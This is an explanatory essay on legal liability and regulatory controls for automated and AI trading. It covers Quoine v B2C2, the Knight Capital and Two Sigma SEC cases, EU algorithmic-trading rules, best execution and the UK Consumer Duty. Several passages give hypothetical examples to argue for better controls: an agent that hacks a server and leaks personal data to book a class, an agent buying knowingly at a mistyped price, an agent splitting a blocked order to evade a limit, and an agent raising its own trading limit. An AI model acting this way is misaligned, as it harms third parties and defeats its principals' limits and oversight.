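B2C2 sold 309.2518 ether for 3,092.517116 bitcoin, in 13 trades by the appeal judges' count and seven by the trial judge's. At the going rate of about 0.04 bitcoin per ether, the ether was worth roughly 12.4 bitcoin. Pulsar had only about 13.5 bitcoin in its account, but the exchange debited more than 3,000 because its designers had not included a check on the balance. Quoine's chief technology officer, Mario Gomez Lozada, blamed "poor design" in his evidence.

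Maxime Boonen, a director of B2C2, wrote the price of 10 bitcoin into his software as a fallback. The software normally calculated its prices from the 20 best orders on each side of the book, ignoring very small ones, and with no orders to use it would have stopped. Boonen therefore added artificial "deep prices" so that it could always produce a quote. For ether, these were 10 bitcoin when selling and 0.00001 when buying. He explained that they had to be good enough that B2C2 "would not regret it" if somebody accepted.

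Quoine argued that Boonen had deliberately set up the software to profit from other people's errors. Its expert pointed out that the selling price had once been close to infinity, then about 50 bitcoin, and that Boonen had cut it to 10 in June 2016, when the exchange might have rejected a higher price. The software also limited the amount of ether in each order but not the amount of bitcoin B2C2 could receive for it. Boonen accepted that avoiding rejection was one of his reasons. He also said that, after B2C2 started trading the volatile South African rand, he had been replacing a single number used for all currency pairs with a separate number for each pair. The trial judge, Simon Thorley, believed him and concluded that the fallback was opportunistic but not sinister.

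On 20 April, strongly encouraged by Pulsar, Lozada cancelled the trades and reversed the payments. B2C2 sued because Quoine's terms described a filled order as "irreversible". Quoine relied on a risk statement on its website that let it cancel trades made at an "aberrant value", but the courts held that this statement had not become part of the contract. Thorley ruled for B2C2. In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), four of the five judges in the Singapore Court of Appeal agreed that Quoine had broken its contract, though the court rejected B2C2's separate claim that Quoine had held the bitcoin on trust. The amount of damages was left for a later hearing.

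### The majority's test of knowledge

Quoine's most difficult defence was mistake. In Singapore, one party's mistake can undo a contract in two ways. The contract is void if the other party actually knew of a mistake about a fundamental term, such as the price. A court can also set the contract aside under the more flexible rules of equity if the other party ought to have known of the mistake and behaved unconscionably. Both rules depend on what somebody knew when the contract was made, but nobody at B2C2 knew at 11.52 p.m. that there was a contract.

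Thorley examined what the programmer knew and intended when he wrote the relevant code. B2C2's software was deterministic, so the same input always produced the same output. Chief Justice Sundaresh Menon, who wrote for the majority on appeal, agreed that such a program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so the relevant knowledge is the programmer's.

Menon, however, extended the period to run from the writing of the code until the contract was made, and he also counted the knowledge of whoever was running the program. Otherwise, a trader could learn that a customer was about to make a mistake, leave the software running to exploit it, and avoid responsibility because the code had been written a year earlier.

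Critics of Thorley's approach had objected that a programmer cannot know about a mistake that hasn't happened yet. Menon replied that the programmer need not foresee the particular mistake. The Singapore Court of Appeal asked whether Boonen knew, or ought to have known, that only a mistaken party would accept the offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of such a mistake.

On the evidence, he was not. Boonen knew that the order book might empty and that his fallback price would then take effect, but he thought a trade at that price unlikely and had not considered customers with loans. He had changed some of B2C2's code on 13 April, the day of Quoine's error, but Thorley accepted that Boonen had known nothing about the error. The majority also thought the customers had made the wrong kind of mistake, because their belief that the exchange would work properly was about the circumstances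 of a trade and not its terms.

At 6.15 the morning after the trades, Boonen emailed Quoine under the subject line "Major Quoine database breakdown, please call us urgently". Quoine argued that this showed he knew there had been a mistake. Menon answered that the email showed only what Boonen thought after the trades. If anything, Menon reasoned, it helped B2C2, because someone who had planned to exploit such a breakdown would hardly have reacted that way.

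The majority applied a process-based standard to a windfall, judging Boonen's choice of price by his reasons for it and not holding the size of the gain against those reasons. Thorley had good evidence of the reasons because the software had a history of changes, two experts had studied the code, and Quoine's lawyers could cross-examine Boonen about why he had replaced 50 with 10.

### Lord Mance's dissent

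Jonathan Mance, the fifth judge, agreed with the majority on most of the case. He accepted that, strictly speaking, the customers had made no mistake about a term, but he would have let Quoine cancel the trades under the rules of equity. He thought the majority's test was almost impossible to meet, because Boonen would have needed either to foresee that night's breakdown or to believe, months earlier, that any trade at 10 bitcoin must be an error.

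The test also left out the state of the market when the trade took place, which is the evidence courts normally find most useful in a case about mistake. If a seller mistakenly quotes a price per pound instead of per piece, a buyer who knows the market will realise it. Mance saw no reason to ignore the market just because the buyer had used a computer.

Mance therefore asked what a reasonable trader who knew the circumstances would have thought of these trades. Nothing had happened in the wider market to explain a price 250 times the usual one, so the trader could only have concluded that there had been a major error. B2C2 was connected to 15 exchanges and could see that nothing in the wider market explained the price, and Boonen's email showed that he too had concluded there was a major error. "Computers are outworkers, not overlords," Mance wrote, and he did not think that traders who used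 them had agreed to be bound by an obvious malfunction.

Menon considered this kind of test artificial. The parties had chosen to trade by algorithm without bargaining for a right to review the results, so he thought a court should not give them "another last look" at the terms. Traders need to know which trades will stand, and B2C2's software had already sold almost a third of the bitcoin on nine exchanges before Quoine reversed the payments. Mance replied that a court can refuse to cancel a trade if doing so would harm an innocent third party, or if the other side has suffered some detriment, and that nobody had raised such an objection here. He also did not regard Quoine's carelessness as decisive, since the same breakdown could have happened if a mouse had eaten through a cable.

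Mance's reasoning starts from an absurd result, but little of it relies on hindsight. The market price of 0.04 was available at 11.52 p.m. to anyone who looked. In his test, he imagines someone looking at that price without any later information. Boonen wrote his email the next morning, but it is fair evidence of what he would have thought at midnight, because the market had not changed materially overnight.

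Mance's dissent is also fairly narrow. Fountain Court, the chambers of a barrister who acted for B2C2, summarises it as requiring that the parties actually knew of a fundamental mistake as soon as they saw the trade. Mance left open what should happen if a trader merely ought to have realised there was a mistake. A price 250 times too high is easy to recognise as a mistake, but a price 20% too high might just be a bad bargain.

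### Who is bound by an automated contract

All five judges accepted that the two sets of software had made contracts between the companies and customers they traded for. The Singapore Court of Appeal relied on a 2007 English case, *Software Solutions Partners*, about software that issued insurance policies automatically. The insurers had set the conditions in advance, and each policy bound them even before they knew it existed.

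US law reaches the same result by statute. Under Section 14 of the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model law that nearly every state has adopted, the "electronic agents" of two parties can form a contract even if no individual was aware of their actions or reviewed the terms. An "electronic agent" here is an automated program, with none of a human agent's duties. The section prevents a company from escaping a contract merely because no employee saw it. It does not establish whether the program followed its owner's instructions, or who should bear the cost if it didn't.

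The 2024 Model Law on Automated Contracting, which the UN's trade law commission wrote for countries to adopt, goes further. It attributes a system's action according to whatever procedure the parties have agreed on. If they have not agreed on one, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system to take it. Broadly, the other party cannot rely on an action that the user could not reasonably have expected if that party knew or should have known that the user did not expect it.

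The Business Times' *Who is accountable when an AI agent decides?* describes how Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a traveller in 2022 that he could claim a bereavement discount after booking. The airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own words. A Canadian tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and ordered the airline to pay. US courts are likely to reach a similar result. Mondaq's article on AI systems that can spend money explains that if an AI system makes a transaction under some delegated authority, the law will probably treat it as the user's own.

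So if the retired teacher's agent buys shares, she owns them and owes the price. Whether she can recover a loss from the company that supplied the agent is a separate question. A working group convened by Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority considered such questions in a May 2026 discussion paper. They are difficult because many companies may be involved. One builds the model, others provide the tools, the platform and the cloud servers, another deploys the agent, and each controls only part of what happens.

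The Business Times illustrates the problem with the example of an agent told to book a class for its user at midnight. The server holding her data is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into it and leaks other people's personal information in the process. In its reasoning log, the agent recognises that the step is serious and that it would normally ask her first, but notes that she is asleep and the class might fill up. A claimant in negligence has to prove that somebody owed a duty of care, breached it and caused the loss. A bank can foresee that its trading agent may lose money, even if it can't predict the exact glitch. It is much harder to argue that anyone should have foreseen that a request to book a class would lead to a cyberattack. An ordinary customer will also struggle to obtain the logs, code and training data that might show which company was at fault.

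One alternative is to make a particular company pay regardless of fault. The newspaper's columnist, an executive at Singapore's government technology agency, objects that companies would lose the incentive to test their agents thoroughly, because they would face the same liability whether or not they did. This objection is overstated, because thorough testing should prevent some accidents, and a company that has to pay for every accident saves money by having fewer of them. The stronger argument against no-fault liability for trading agents is that markets cause losses too, so a supplier that had to refund every losing trade would be insuring its customers against ordinary investment risk.

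### When nobody wrote the choice in advance

The majority's test suits software whose programmer made the relevant choice. Thorley expected the law to develop, particularly for a computer that could be said to have "a mind of its own". Simmons & Simmons and The Business Times doubt that the test will work for AI systems, because these systems do not simply follow their programmers' rules.

Whether the test works depends less on whether the software is deterministic than on whether a person chose its answer in advance. The test worked in *Quoine* because Boonen had picked the number 10 and could explain why. A developer can often set a language model to give the same answer every time it receives the same prompt, but nobody will have chosen that answer in advance.

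An AI agent might find ether on sale at 0.004 bitcoin because the seller mistyped 0.04, write in its log, "This looks like a typing error. Buy as much as possible before they correct it", and do so. A human buyer who wrote that would lose the contract, because he knew the price was a mistake. Under the majority's test, the agent's owner would probably keep the ether, because the programmer never thought about this offer and the owner was asleep. The majority wanted to avoid a rule that would let anyone escape the law of mistake by trading through software, but for AI agents their test comes close to creating one.

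The smallest change would be to focus on what the deployer (the person or firm running the agent) knew. Menon's test already counts that knowledge up to the moment of the contract, so it would cover a firm whose staff read the log and let the agent continue. It would miss most trades that happen when nobody is watching. B2C2's two founders monitored their software only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., and the disputed trades came nearly six hours later. Courts treat deliberately avoiding the facts as knowledge, but being asleep isn't deliberate avoidance.

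A court could go further and treat the deployer as knowing whatever the agent recorded, much as the law often attributes a human agent's knowledge to the principal. That would deal with the typing error. However, an agent's stated reasons may not be what produced the trade, and a firm could avoid the rule by not logging them.

Another possible standard is the agent's mandate. Menon described the parties in *Quoine* as content to accept what their algorithms did, at least "within the ambit of their programmed parameters". An AI agent's mandate is the nearest equivalent to those parameters. It is a natural standard for a dispute between the principal and the supplier if it contains real limits, not just a goal like "Maximize yield", which Mondaq gives as a typical instruction. It is less useful between buyer and seller, who usually can't see each other's instructions unless the agent presents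 a signed mandate that the other side can check. Following the mandate also doesn't make a trade fair to the other side, because almost any trading mandate allows an agent to buy cheap ether, even when the price is a typing error.

Mance's approach depends on what a reasonable person would have noticed, so a court does not have to establish anyone's state of mind. The court needs only the order and the market data from that moment, so the test works the same way for a fallback price and a language model. The Model Law's rule on unexpected actions is similar. The disadvantage is uncertainty about when a strange price becomes an obvious error, but an exchange can reduce this by writing rules in advance. Quoine's witnesses said that major stock exchanges, and cryptocurrency exchanges such as Coinbase and Kraken, had rules for cancelling clearly erroneous trades. Thorley excluded this evidence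 because those exchanges had put such rules in their terms and Quoine had not.

Mance's test is the best of these for disputes between the two sides of a trade, because a firm gains no advantage under it by knowing less about its own agent. The principal's dispute with the supplier needs a different test. Say the teacher's agent misreads a decimal point and pays $500 each for eight shares that trade at $2, spending $4,000 on shares worth $16. She could ask for the trade with the seller to be cancelled on Mance's approach, since any trader would see the error. She would probably be bound under the majority's test, unless someone on the seller's side had set out to exploit such errors or had noticed this one in time. The mandate alone would not help her against the supplier, because she allowed up to 10% of her account in one company and $4,000 is only 8%. She would have to show that the agent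 failed to check the price.

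## Knight Capital and Two Sigma: penalties for missing controls

Courts usually examine a decision after somebody has lost money on it. Financial regulators also require trading firms to have controls beforehand, such as order limits, tests of new software and a way to switch a system off. A firm that lacks a required control breaks the rules even if its trading is profitable.

The SEC has penalised two firms over missing controls. Knight Capital, a broker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when its software sent out millions of orders by mistake. Two Sigma, which manages hedge funds, left its trading models open to unauthorised changes for years.

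### Knight's 45 minutes

In 2012 Knight handled about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares. An automated router called SMARS took in customers' "parent" orders and split them into smaller "child" orders, which it sent to the exchanges. The account in the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) begins nine years before the loss:

1. In 2003 Knight stopped using a function called Power Peg but left its code on the router's servers. Power Peg counted the shares traded for each parent order and stopped sending child orders once the parent was filled.
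2. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to another part of the router's code. Power Peg could no longer tell when to stop, but Knight did not retest it.
3. In July 2012 Knight wrote new code so that its customers could join a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors' orders, due to start on 1 August. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting on each order, that had once switched on Power Peg. Knight meant to delete Power Peg at the same time.
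4. From 27 July Knight installed the new code in stages. A technician missed one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a check.
5. On 1 August, from about 8.01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.
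6. The market opened at 9.30. Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which kept sending child orders for parent orders that were already filled.

Over about 45 minutes, the router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of shares it did not want, and it had sold short about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. While trying to fix the problem, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers began running Power Peg too.

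The trades also moved prices. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading. Some other traders got worse or better prices as a result.

Knight failed the last two of the five review questions. Its customers had made ordinary decisions to trade, but the router did not execute the trades as they had decided, and nobody monitoring the router could stop it quickly.

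### The market access rule

The SEC charged Knight under Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which it had adopted in November 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to have controls and procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the financial, regulatory and other risks of that access. The SEC found that Knight had breached several parts of the rule.

| What the rule requires | What the SEC found at Knight |
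|---|---|
| Controls that block orders once the firm passes a preset capital limit | The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but going over it did not stop any orders. |
| Controls that block erroneous or duplicate orders | Knight did not compare the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. |
| Procedures for managing the risks of market access | Knight required no second check on new router code and gave staff no guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system. |
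| A written description of the controls | The description was still incomplete in the summer of 2012. |
| Regular reviews of whether the controls are effective | The reviews did not consider that the router might malfunction. |
| A yearly certificate from the chief executive that the controls comply | The certificate stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. |

Senior staff saw a large position building up when the market opened, but their monitoring tool did not display the limits or send automatic alerts, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight already had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies when losses passed a limit, but it had nothing similar on the router.

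The SEC dated the violation from no later than 14 July 2011, when firms first had to comply with the rule, so Knight was in breach for more than a year, even on days when the router worked perfectly. The remedy also addressed the controls. Knight had to hire an independent consultant to review its software development and risk controls, and it paid a $12 million penalty, about 2.6% of its loss. It settled without admitting or denying the findings.

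Knight also broke rules on short sales that morning by labelling short sales as ordinary ones and by not arranging to borrow the shares. Those breaches depended on what the router did that day, but not on which way prices moved. If the unwanted shares had risen and the shorted ones had fallen, Knight might have made a profit, and the SEC could still have brought the same charges.

It is less certain whether the SEC would have brought the case against Knight without the loss. The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the market access rule and linked it to an incident that had "disrupted the markets". Investigators probably looked at Knight's controls when they did because of the loss.

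The SEC pointed out that a simple double-check could have revealed the missed server. This kind of judgment risks hindsight bias, because after any accident it is easy to find a simple step that would have prevented it, and no firm can take every such step in advance. But Knight had been warned in October 2011, when one of its trading desks accidentally used test data left over from a disaster drill to quote prices in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system involved and added an item to a checklist, but did not consider more broadly whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

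Knight had also reviewed its controls before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, which is a poor way to discover a missing one. A better review of an AI agent would start with what could go wrong, such as a repeated order or an old price, and look for a control that would stop each problem. The principal could then learn that a control was missing before losing any money.

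### Two Sigma's unguarded models

Knight's staff did not know about the missed server. At Two Sigma, staff had recognised the weakness years before the firm dealt with it.

Two Sigma uses computer models to forecast how securities will perform and to decide what to buy and sell for its clients. In January 2025 the SEC brought a settled case against the firm for breaching its duties to those clients. Employees had recognised by March 2019 that people at the firm could change live trading models without approval, but Two Sigma did not fix the problem until August 2023. In the meantime, one employee made unauthorised changes to more than a dozen models. The firm paid $90 million in penalties and repaid $165 million to the clients who had lost money. (The case also included a separate charge, about agreements that departing employees had to sign.)

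The SEC sued the employee, Jian Wu, that September. According to the SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025), Wu secretly changed at least fourteen models between November 2021 and August 2023. He allegedly told Two Sigma that the models were producing unique forecasts when they were in effect copying other models at the firm.

A copied forecast can do damage even if the original is good. Suppose a fund invests $10 million based on each of three models it believes are independent. If the third secretly copies the first, the fund has $20 million invested based on one forecast, so it will gain more than planned when that forecast is right and lose more when it is wrong. The SEC alleges that Wu's changes made Two Sigma trade in amounts and concentrations it had not intended, costing certain clients at least $165 million.

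Wu's alleged motive was his pay, which depended partly on how well his models appeared to do. Prosecutors say he wanted to make the models' returns look higher than they were, according to Bloomberg Law's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Tweaked Models to Boost His Pay, US Says* (2025). He allegedly spent part of his pay on a multimillion-dollar apartment in Manhattan, according to Foley & Lardner's *Parallel SEC Criminal Actions Have Not Gone Away* (2025). The law firm adds that he allegedly made further changes to hide the earlier ones after Two Sigma found out, and that Two Sigma dismissed him in 2024. He is charged with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering. If the allegations are true, the missing control allowed Wu to tamper with models whose apparent results helped determine his pay.

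Press reports in 2023 said the changes had led to gains in some Two Sigma funds and losses in others. An investor judging by returns might have praised the firm for one fund and complained about another, although the same weakness led to both results. The firm's total return would also have been a poor guide, because the gains would have hidden some or all of the losses, and one client's gain does not compensate another client for a loss.

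Two Sigma repaid clients based on what the changes had cost them, much as a court awards damages only for a loss that a breach has caused. The penalty, however, was for failing to protect the models, and that failure was the same whether a fund lost or gained money.

The two penalties also show that regulators do not set fines in proportion to losses alone. Knight lost almost three times as much as Two Sigma's clients but paid a penalty less than a seventh as large. One likely reason is that Knight lost its own money, whereas Two Sigma's clients bore the harm at first. Two Sigma had also known about its weakness for years, which may have increased its penalty. These reasons are inferred from two settlements, and the extra charge against Two Sigma makes the two cases harder to compare.

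By the SEC's dates, Two Sigma's staff recognised the weakness more than two and a half years before Wu's first alleged change. During that time there were no losses from tampering to investigate, but anyone who checked who could change a live model could have found the problem.

With an AI agent, the reviewer has to ask the same question about the agent's written instructions, tools and trading limits as about the model, because they also affect what it buys. If an employee of the supplier can edit them without approval, or if the agent can edit them itself, the principal's mandate offers little protection. For example, a 10% limit doesn't constrain an agent that can raise it to 40%, even if the agent never does.

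### EU rules for algorithmic trading

The market access rule leaves many of the details to firms. EU law is more specific. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) sets out what investment firms that trade by algorithm must test, which limits they must set and how they must respond when something goes wrong.

Before a firm launches or substantially updates an algorithm that leads to trades, it must test the algorithm outside its live systems. The tests must show that the algorithm behaves as intended and keeps working in stressed markets. Someone chosen by senior management must then authorise the launch. The firm must also set limits in advance on the number of financial instruments the algorithm trades, the size of its positions, the price, value and number of its orders, and the number of trading venues it uses.

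Once trading begins, the firm must be able to cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". This would have helped Knight to stop, but it does not reverse completed trades, so Knight would still have owned the shares it had already bought.

Staff must also monitor trading in real time, with alerts that appear within five seconds. Knight's router averaged more than 7,000 trades every five seconds, so alerts cannot replace automatic blocks, and the regulation requires both. Neither US case fell under these rules, but several of the rules address the same failures.

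| What went wrong | EU requirement |
|---|---|
| Nobody checked Knight's installation of new code. | A person chosen by senior management must review any material change before the firm makes it. |
| Knight's router kept repeating orders. | After a set number of repeated executions, the system must shut off until a designated person turns it back on. |
| Knight's positions passed their limit and trading continued. | The firm must automatically block or cancel orders that risk breaking its own risk limits. |
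| A Two Sigma employee could change live models without approval. | The firm must restrict critical access to its systems and record who made and who approved each material software change. |

Every year the firm must assess its algorithms, strategies and controls. Its risk managers write a validation report, internal auditors check it if the firm has any, and senior management approves it. The firm must then fix any problems found. As part of the assessment, it tests whether its systems can handle twice the highest volume of messages and trades from the previous six months.

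An annual assessment makes firms look for weaknesses even when they have not lost money, but it can catch only the kinds of failure that its writers are willing to consider. Knight's process failed even though the firm reviewed its controls and its chief executive signed a certificate.

The European Commission's article *Annual self-assessment and validation* has applied since January 2018, with no known changes. In February 2026, the European Securities and Markets Authority, the EU's markets regulator, published non-binding guidance titled *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*. The regulator acknowledges that the regulation containing the article does not specifically address AI, but recommends that firms cover their use of AI in the annual assessment and be able to explain how AI affects their algorithms' decisions.

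In its guidance, the regulator warns that many small adjustments can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. It recommends that firms consider retesting after they retrain a machine-learning component or replace an outside supplier. A firm that uses another company's algorithm also remains fully responsible for complying with the rules. So if a supplier replaces the model behind a firm's trading agent, the firm should treat the agent as changed, even though its own staff have changed no code.

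ESMA's guidance also covers the fault that caused Knight's losses. Firms must check the running total of child orders against the parent order, as well as checking each child order separately, to catch a program stuck in a loop. Traders should not be able to get round a blocked order by splitting it. An AI agent might try this without intending to cheat. If the system rejects its order for $20,000 of a share, sending four orders of $5,000 may look like a sensible solution. A control that adds up the orders will stop this, even if each order would pass on its own.

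These rules bind investment firms, so they do not directly apply to a private investor who runs an agent. FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, has also begun to publish guidance on AI agents.

### Bad decisions inside good controls

Good controls can keep an agent within its authority and stop it from repeatedly sending the same order, but they are much less useful for judging whether it had a sensible reason to buy. The European Commission regulation bases its testing requirements on an algorithm's possible effect on orderly markets, and an algorithm can make terrible investment choices without disturbing the market. The regulation exempts an algorithm that only chooses investments from these requirements if people place the resulting orders by hand.

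Suppose the retired teacher's agent reads an anonymous post claiming that small banks are about to be taken over. It puts her $50,000 into ten of them, $5,000 each, which is within her 10% cap on a single company. It pays normal prices, borrows nothing, and sends no order twice. The rumour is false, the shares fall 30%, and she loses $15,000. Every control worked, but the agent acted on poor information and put all her money into one industry.

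She could add a 20% limit on any industry. That would have cut the loss on the banks to $3,000, but the agent could still follow equally bad rumours about five different industries. Tightening every limit wouldn't solve the problem either, because limits strict enough to prevent any serious mistake would also block most good investments. To judge whether the purchases were sound, she has to look at what the agent read and how it got from there to an order.

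A firm can also have good controls and still lose money through a software failure. The US rule requires controls to be reasonably designed, not perfect. If Knight had checked its servers properly but missed a fault, and an automatic block had stopped the router after 50 trades, the firm might have lost a few thousand dollars, and the SEC would have had little reason to penalise it.

A trade can be proper even when a control is missing. On the morning of 1 August, seven of Knight's eight servers at first filled customers' orders correctly, under the same deficient controls as the eighth. If one of those customers bought a share that later fell, the missing controls did not cause the loss.

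## Rules that look at results: best execution and the UK Consumer Duty

Controls can keep an agent's orders within limits, but customers also care what price they got and whether the service was worth its cost, so some rules cover results. Best execution is a broker's duty to seek the best terms reasonably available for a customer's order. The UK's Consumer Duty sounds broader because it requires financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes. Neither duty requires a firm to refund every losing investment.

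### Best execution

In the US, FINRA's *5310. Best Execution and Interpositioning* requires a broker to use "reasonable diligence" to find the best market for a security, and to trade there so that the customer's price is "as favorable as possible under prevailing market conditions". The rule covers the result as well as the broker's conduct, but only prices available at the time of the trade matter. A customer who paid $50.10 for a share may have a complaint under this rule if the same share was openly on sale on another exchange for $50.00, but a fall to $40 a month later is not grounds for one.

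A better price elsewhere does not prove that a broker breached its duty of best execution, since that price may have lasted a fraction of a second or covered only ten shares. To judge the broker's diligence, FINRA considers the character of the market, the size and type of the order, the number of markets the broker checked, how accessible the quoted price was, and the terms of the customer's order. If a security has few quoted prices, the broker needs a written procedure for finding the best market, which might include looking at earlier trades or asking other firms for quotes.

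A broker that does not check every order must carry out "regular and rigorous" reviews of its results at least once a quarter, for each security and type of order. It must compare the prices its customers received with those they could have received in competing markets, and also consider speed, costs and the likelihood that an order is filled. If the broker finds a material difference, it must change where it sends orders or justify not doing so. JD Supra's *FINRA issues guidance on best execution* adds that brokers must analyse each order individually when they fill it themselves instead of sending it to an outside market.

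These reviews can reveal a harm too small for any one customer to notice. Some trading firms pay brokers to send them customers' orders, and Mondaq's *FINRA Cautions Firms on Best Execution and Payment for Order Flow* quotes FINRA's warning that such payments must not interfere with best execution. If one of these arrangements costs customers half a cent a share, the loss on a 100-share order is 50 cents, which can't be distinguished from ordinary price movements. Over a million such orders, the loss is $500,000, and a quarterly comparison should show it.

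EU law combines effort and result in a similar way. Article 27 of MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, requires firms to take "all sufficient steps" to obtain the best possible result for a client, considering factors such as price, costs, speed and the likelihood of completing the trade. For retail clients, the main test is the total they pay, including costs. Firms must also monitor how well their arrangements work and correct any weaknesses.

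Both sets of rules make an exception for customers' instructions. Under the FINRA rule, a broker need not look for a better market if the customer has told it, unprompted, to use a particular one. An AI agent that tells the broker which exchange to use may therefore give up some of its principal's protection.

### Implementation shortfall

Implementation shortfall measures how much a trader loses between deciding on a trade and completing it. For a purchase, leaving out fees, the formula is:

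shortfall = (price paid − price at the decision) / price at the decision

Suppose the retired teacher's agent decides to buy 80 shares when the price is $50.00, and the broker fills the order at $50.10. The shortfall is 0.10 / 50.00 = 0.2%, or 20 basis points (a basis point is a hundredth of a percentage point). She has paid $8 more than the shares would have cost at the decision price, whatever the share price does next. For a sale, the sign is reversed, so there is a shortfall when the order is filled below the decision price.

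| Later share price | Change since the decision at $50.00 | Cost of execution | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| $60 | +$800 | −$8 | +$792 |
| $40 | −$800 | −$8 | −$808 |

The $8 is a fairer basis for judging the agent than the $792 or the $808, because a reviewer can judge it against the market price at the moment of the decision and the price of the same share on other markets at that time. There is no such benchmark for the profit, because nobody can observe what a careful agent would have chosen instead.

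Luck also affects a fill much less than it affects a year's profit, because the price has less time to move. A share with a volatility of 30% a year typically moves by about 10 basis points in a minute and about 3,000 in a year, so a year's profit is a very noisy measure of an agent's skill. If a minute passes between the decision and the fill, a shortfall of 20 basis points on one order could easily be bad luck. But over 400 orders, the typical error in the average falls to about half a basis point (10 / √400), as long as the luck on each order is independent. An agent whose shortfall still averages 20 basis points has a problem with execution, unless it trades shares that are expensive for everyone to trade.

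Either the agent or the broker may cause a shortfall. Suppose the agent decides to buy when the price is $50.00, then spends 40 seconds writing up its reasons before it sends the order. The price rises to $50.07 during the delay, and the order fills at $50.10. FINRA's measure of price improvement starts from the best quote when the market receives the order, so it would show a difference of 3 cents a share. The other 7 cents came from the agent's delay. To separate the two amounts, a reviewer needs the times of the decision, the order and the fill.

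That dependence on timestamps is also a weakness, because an agent that records its decision late will appear to trade more cheaply than it does. Unfilled orders are another problem. If the agent offers $49.90 and the share rises to $52 without a trade, the formula has no purchase price to use. Fuller versions of the measure count the missed gain as a cost, but that gain depends on how the share price moved later, so the measure again partly reflects luck.

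A low shortfall also doesn't show whether the agent should have bought the share. The agent that acted on a rumour and put the teacher's savings into ten small banks would have scored well, because it paid normal prices.

### What the Consumer Duty requires

The Consumer Duty covers firms that the UK regulator, the FCA, authorises when they serve retail customers. It does not protect professional clients, such as those in the XY case. In a letter to investment firms, the FCA explains that they must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. More detailed rules cover four "outcomes":

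- **Products and services:** the product must suit the needs of a specified group of customers.
- **Price and value:** the price must be reasonable for the benefit customers receive.
- **Consumer understanding:** the firm must communicate in a way that helps customers make informed decisions in time.
- **Consumer support:** the firm must help customers use what they have bought, without unreasonable barriers.

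Investment profit is not on the list. A firm cannot control whether a share price rises, but it largely controls its product design, charges, explanations and customer service.

Even the price and value outcome can be judged before the return is known. A slide deck by the law firm CMS gives the example of an investment that is poor value because its total charges exceed the return it is expected to earn above cash. Suppose a fund is expected to earn 2% a year more than a savings account before charges, and it charges 2.5% a year. Its customers can expect to end up with less than they would have in the savings account, so the fund is poor value even if it happens to gain 15% in its first year.

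The Duty also has a test of reasonableness. The FCA's *PRIN 2A.7 General* requires a firm to do what one could reasonably expect of a prudent firm that carries on the same activity with the same product and takes appropriate account of its customers' needs. What is reasonable depends on factors such as the product's risks and complexity, the customer's financial capability, and the firm's role. This resembles the "reasonably competent adviser" test in the XY case. But the FCA's guidance expects a firm to do more than find one reasonable solution. The firm should also consider whether that solution works for all the customers it affects, and what it could do for those it does not suit.

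An ordinary investment loss does not in itself breach the Duty. IR Global's *The new FCA Consumer Duty* explains that firms need not protect customers from risks the customers understand and accept, such as a loss of capital. If the teacher lived in Britain and the drug maker's shares halved, the loss alone would not mean that the firm running her agent had breached the Duty. She would have a better case if the firm had led her to believe that the agent could not lose money, or if it had offered people who could not afford a loss an agent that trades individual companies' shares.

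Firms must still monitor actual results and respond to them. According to the FCA's *FG22/5 Final non-Handbook Guidance for firms on the Consumer Duty* (2022), systematically poorer outcomes for a particular group "may indicate" a breach. Browne Jacobson's *Consumer Duty* quotes an example from the guidance in which customers cancelled 40% of the contracts sold by telephone within a year. The FCA treats this figure as a sign that the firm might be selling to the wrong people and should investigate, but it does not treat each cancelled contract as a breach. Despite its wording, the Duty is therefore mostly a process-based standard that uses results to show where the process may be failing.

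Under the guidance, a firm is subject to the Duty if it has "material influence" over retail customers' outcomes. A firm that only supplies IT systems, or manages money under a mandate set by an independent professional client, does not have that influence. This depends on the firm's role in practice, whatever the contracts say. An authorised firm whose agent picks investments for people like the teacher therefore probably could not avoid the Duty by arguing that it only supplied software.

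### The Mills Review

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030 and beyond. *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), published in July, describes five roles for the person using AI. An "operator" uses it as a tool, a "collaborator" works alongside it, and a "consultant" guides it and makes the decision. An "approver" authorises actions the AI has prepared. An "observer" sets limits in advance and watches what happens, which is the position of anyone whose AI agent trades without asking for approval.

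Mills concludes that the Consumer Duty works well for the first three roles but less well for the last. An agent may make thousands of small decisions, and a customer who consented only at the start may not understand what it is doing months later. She may also lose money before she notices a problem.

Mills does not propose a new regime. Firms remain responsible for the services they provide, including when they use another company's model. Senior managers must still take "reasonable steps" to prevent breaches in the areas they run, though he expects it will be harder for them to show they had meaningful control. He recommends that the FCA clarify what its existing rules require in such cases.

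Responsibility is harder to trace when a bank, a model developer and a customer's own agent all contribute to one transaction. Mills predicts that a bank unsure who would pay for an outside agent's mistake will ask the customer to confirm every step. That would protect the bank, but the customer would again have to approve each trade.

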